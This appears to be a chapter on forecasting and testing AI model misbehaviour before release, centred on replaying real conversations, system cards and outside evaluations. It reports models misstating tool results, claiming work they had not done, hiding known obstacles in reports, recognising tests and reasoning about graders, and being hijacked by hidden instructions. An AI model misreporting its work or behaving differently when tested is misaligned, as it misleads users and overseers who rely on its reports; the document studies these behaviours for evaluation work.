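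Flattery affected so many answers that expert testers could sense it without looking for it. A commonsense error is much easier to point to, because the tester can show exactly what is wrong with the model's plan, but it may be far rarer. If it occurs in one conversation in 10,000, ten testers who hold 100 conversations each have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Their chances improve a lot if somebody tells them to ask about errands, cooking and travel.

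The GPT-4o update also shows why a developer has to test the final combination of changes, as Jo's trials with a long prompt did.

### Replaying old conversations

Fixed tests and expert testers cover only the situations that somebody thought of, while an A/B test exposes real users to the new model. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that uses real situations without exposing anyone. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

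1. A program draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For every kind on the list, a model judge with fixed instructions labels each reply. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast for the new model.
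5. After the release, the same judge with the same instructions labels a sample of real conversations, which shows how good the forecast was.

For example, if a user had asked GPT-5.2 how to get a car washed, GPT-5.4 would receive the same question with the same earlier messages, and nobody would act on its answer.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They removed names and other identifying information. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all reasoning versions.

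The tests left out conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and all traffic from business subscriptions and other companies' software. The results therefore describe ChatGPT as individuals use it, and don't cover uses such as a shop's assistant that runs on the same model with the shop's own instructions.

A replay also covers only one reply, so it ends before the user could object that the car has to be at the car wash. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, though they were not forecasting this kind of error.

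### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI tested the method on three releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

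The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers could compare the simulation with an older method, in which OpenAI tests a new model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The rates of these nine kinds changed 27 times over the three releases, 13 times by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and the older method predicted 7 (54%). On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older method 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

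The 92% figure is of limited use before a release, because a developer then knows only the predicted changes, not which rates will actually change by that much. In the published figures, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them, which is still a useful record.

For the size of a rate, the researchers measure how many times too high or too low the forecast was:

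error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.67. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much closer than that and others much worse. The rates in this table are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
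|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Claiming experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

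The method did best in the first row, where it predicted that a misbehaviour would triple. In the last row, it predicted a large fall in something that instead became three times as common.

A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. This takes no extra work and was about as accurate as the simulation, which came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but was no better on average. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. It was also closer than the older method's estimates in 6 of 9 comparisons. Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat that result as confirmed.

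To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The largest errors remained, so the main cause was a difference between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, and have since addressed this. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between successive models, so the newest conversations are probably the best to replay.

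The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success. Using the browser as a calculator first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that release. This misbehaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find a rare one.

### Why a replay looks less like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with users. To measure how recognisable various tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each was real or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests.

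The difference comes from the prompts. In its written reasoning, the judge mostly cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A replayed prompt has none of these unless the original user included them. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

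The researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for thoughts about graders or oversight. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replays, but in 76% of tests designed to tempt a model into cheating.

The same problem may affect commonsense tests. "The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" reads like a riddle, so a model may detect a trick that it would miss in a long conversation about weekend chores. No experiment has measured the size of this effect. If it is large, fixed tests overstate how well models do in ordinary use, and replays of conversations about errands would show the difference.

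### Which misbehaviours OpenAI measured

Commonsense errors were not among the 20 kinds. Eleven involved disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment, extremism, helping with self-harm and encouraging delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tools, hiding uncertainty and claiming to work in the background.

Some of the nine come close to testing common sense. One covers claims of first-hand experience of the physical world, which resemble the shopkeeping agent's promise to deliver goods while wearing a blazer. Another, "confirmation hacking", means asking needless questions instead of doing the task, which most people would consider poor judgement. But the judge counts a reply as presenting fabricated facts only if the model's own reasoning indicates that they are false. A model that recommended walking to the car wash, with no sign in its reasoning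 that this was wrong, would pass on all 20.

OpenAI points out that the method could estimate any property of a model's behaviour. A developer could give the judge another question, such as whether the user would reach their goal by following the advice. But the judge would have to notice errors such as the missing car without help. Judges on the fixed tests were given the correct explanation, and nobody has written one for a random conversation. Before trusting such a judge, a developer would have to insert known errors into replayed answers and count how many the judge catches.

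### How many replays it takes

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the probability that n random replays contain none is

P(none) = (1 − p)^n

For a failure in one conversation in 10,000, that is 0.74 with 3,000 replays and 0.05 with 30,000. These figures assume that the judge recognises every failure. If it catches only one in five, p is effectively one in 50,000, and 30,000 replays are more likely than not to reveal nothing:

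| Replays | Failures expected | Chance of finding none, perfect judge | Chance of finding none, judge that catches one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 300,000 | 30 | almost 0 | 0.002 |

Finding a failure is also easier than measuring its rate. Three failures in 30,000 replays are consistent with any true rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. A judge that wrongly flags one sound answer in 1,000 would add about 30 false reports to the three real ones, and people would have to read them all.

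Williams and colleagues used similar arithmetic in their search for new misbehaviours in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They could rule out new misbehaviours with a rate above about 0.003%, assuming that their audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 conversations. OpenAI warns that its simulations can't measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a million replays.

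A developer can find more failures in the same number of conversations by concentrating on those where failures are likely, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare dangers. Suppose that 2% of conversations ask for a practical plan and that the model's plan fails in one of 200 of these, or one in 10,000 conversations overall. A random sample of 5,000 conversations would contain half a failure on average. If a program first picks out the requests for plans and the developer replays 5,000 of those, the developer should find about 25 failures. Multiplying the failure rate among these requests by 2% gives their contribution to the overall rate. The developer still needs a smaller sample of the other conversations to find errors in those the program did not recognise as requests for plans.

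### Replays with public conversations

Outsiders cannot access ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used WildChat, a public set of a million conversations. WildChat's creators collected it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

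The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of several OpenAI models. A failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. In the main study's comparison for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. A few large errors pull these averages above the median of 1.5. Forecasts from WildChat were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often.

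WildChat is out of date, and most of its conversations are short. About two thirds of those sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Estimates based on it had errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour that depend most on tools and longer tasks as for the other kinds. It could still suit a study of everyday advice, since many practical questions are short and everyday facts, such as how car washes work, haven't changed since 2023.

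Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 as the judge. It reported anything it judged misaligned, without a list of faults to check for. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri tests models in elaborate scenarios about deception and power, while WildChat contains ordinary chat. The researchers suggest that both may partly measure general quality, including ordinary faults such as weak handling of uncertainty. So a ranking of this kind can't show which models have more common sense.

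### Replays for agents

An agent is harder to replay because its actions change things outside the conversation. If an unreleased model replayed the Stockholm café's decisions with working tools, it might order another 120 eggs. Williams and colleagues avoid this by having a second model simulate each tool's results.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original record of the task, the files as they were at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulation 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

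Software tasks are easier to test this way because a program can restore the files exactly. That isn't possible with a kitchen, and a model used to simulate the results of ordering eggs would itself have to know that the café has no stove.

### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers misuse, health, factual errors, deception and dangerous capabilities at length. It mentions that OpenAI teaches common sense, including "what common sense looks like in agentic environments". The tests that follow are mainly about permission, for example whether the model accepts a refusal or avoids attacking a system without permission. An agent could pass these tests and still make commonsense mistakes, such as ordering eggs it can't cook.

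The card's contents list has no heading for everyday reasoning in the chapters on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring. Some of the tests are related to it, however:

| Subject | Closest test of GPT-6 Astra | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday judgement | Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files or contacts | Harmful outcomes in 3.4% of cases, against 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Plans that harm nobody but can't work |
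| False premises | A task that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often | False assumptions in the user's own question |
| Consistency | Up to 15 attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions | At least one success in 8.5% of cases, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether an ordinary question gets a correct answer every time |
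| Accuracy | Conversations in which users had reported a factual error | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol | Errors that users didn't notice |

The accuracy test starts only from real conversations in which a user spotted a mistake. OpenAI warns that these cases are unusually hard and that the error rates don't apply to normal use.

The card also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the result reflects risks inside the company more than risks in public use. Six days after publication, it added a warning that a test without failures doesn't prove the model reliable in other settings. It later corrected the health scores because it had made a mistake in running the tests, so it is worth checking a card's change log before relying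 on a number.

OpenAI's later card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) repeats the test with the missing search tool and adds one called "Blocker Deception". The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also has a "Blocker Deception" section. According to Mowshowitz's summary of that card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Leaving out a known obstacle is a failure of honesty, but like missing a prerequisite, it can lead the user to go ahead with a plan that won't work.

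A developer may have run tests that its card doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Sol as a model for everyday work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on an evaluation called LifeVal at about a seventh of the cost. Humanity's First Exam compared GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 on the same questions, but its results appeared a week after GPT-6.2's release.

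Readers should also check which reasoning setting a score comes from. In a card for an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because these account for the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest. A high score on a reasoning benchmark may therefore come from a slower, more expensive setting than most people use. Since some models answered the car wash question correctly only in a reasoning mode, developers should test everyday advice at the lowest setting too.

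### Outside checks

Outside testing has long required either the testers to send their questions to the developer, which may train on them, or the developer to hand over its model and risk losing a trade secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to avoid both risks by running the model on the questions inside a sealed computing environment. Cryptographic checks confirm that Google can't see the questions and that the testers can't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

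According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. Google's announcement gives no scores. The pilot shows that the procedure works, but the model was small and had been on the market since 2025, so it is still unclear whether a developer would accept such a test before a major release.

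Keeping questions secret would help with commonsense tests, since the car wash question lost much of its value once it became widely known. But outsiders, who found the faulty questions in HellaSwag by reading them, could not check a secret test. The testing organisation would have to try its questions on people first and publish how well those people did.

The US standards agency NIST runs a programme with a similar aim, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Developers can volunteer models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment that reduces the risk of contamination.

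Governments have also begun to publish advice on how to run tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which a program, often a language model, grades the answers. It refers readers to a NIST draft, AI 800-2. The network chose the subject because new outside testers will probably start with automated evaluations, which are easy to repeat on many models. The network also warns that these evaluations have particular limitations. For everyday reasoning, the most serious is probably that the models grading the answers also make mistakes.

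Laws on frontier AI address much larger dangers than commonsense errors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Useless advice about a car wash falls far below that threshold, however many people receive it. A company whose assistant misleads a customer may still be liable under ordinary consumer or contract law, so companies that deploy a model have their own reason to test it.

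### What a business can test itself

A business knows things about its assistant that the model's developer doesn't, such as the assistant's instructions, its tools and what customers ask. The business should therefore test the complete assistant at the reasoning setting customers will get.

A furniture shop, for example, might begin by listing the conditions that its own advice depends on. A sofa has to fit through the door, a customer collecting it needs a large enough vehicle, and somebody has to be at home for a delivery. For each condition, staff can write a minimal pair, such as one question about collecting a sofa and one about collecting a lamp, and ask a few colleagues who haven't seen the answers to try both.

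Each question needs several tries. If an assistant makes no mistakes in 300 independent tries, its true failure rate on such questions is probably below 1%. Five tries at each of 60 questions are much stronger evidence than 300 tries at a single question, which leave the other 59 untested.

Once the assistant is in use, the business can replay its own conversations, with customers' permission and without their names, whenever the developer updates the model. Most of the work is reading the answers. At one minute each, 3,000 answers take a person 50 hours and 30,000 take 500 hours. A model judge can reduce the reading by flagging suspicious answers, as long as people also read a random sample of the ones it passed. For each answer, they should ask what would happen if the customer did exactly what it suggested.

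An agent that spends money should first work with simulated suppliers. Ordinary software rules, such as a limit on quantities, can then catch mistakes that the tests miss. If staff had been required to approve any new kind of ingredient, the café's baristas could have mentioned before the eggs arrived that there was no stove.
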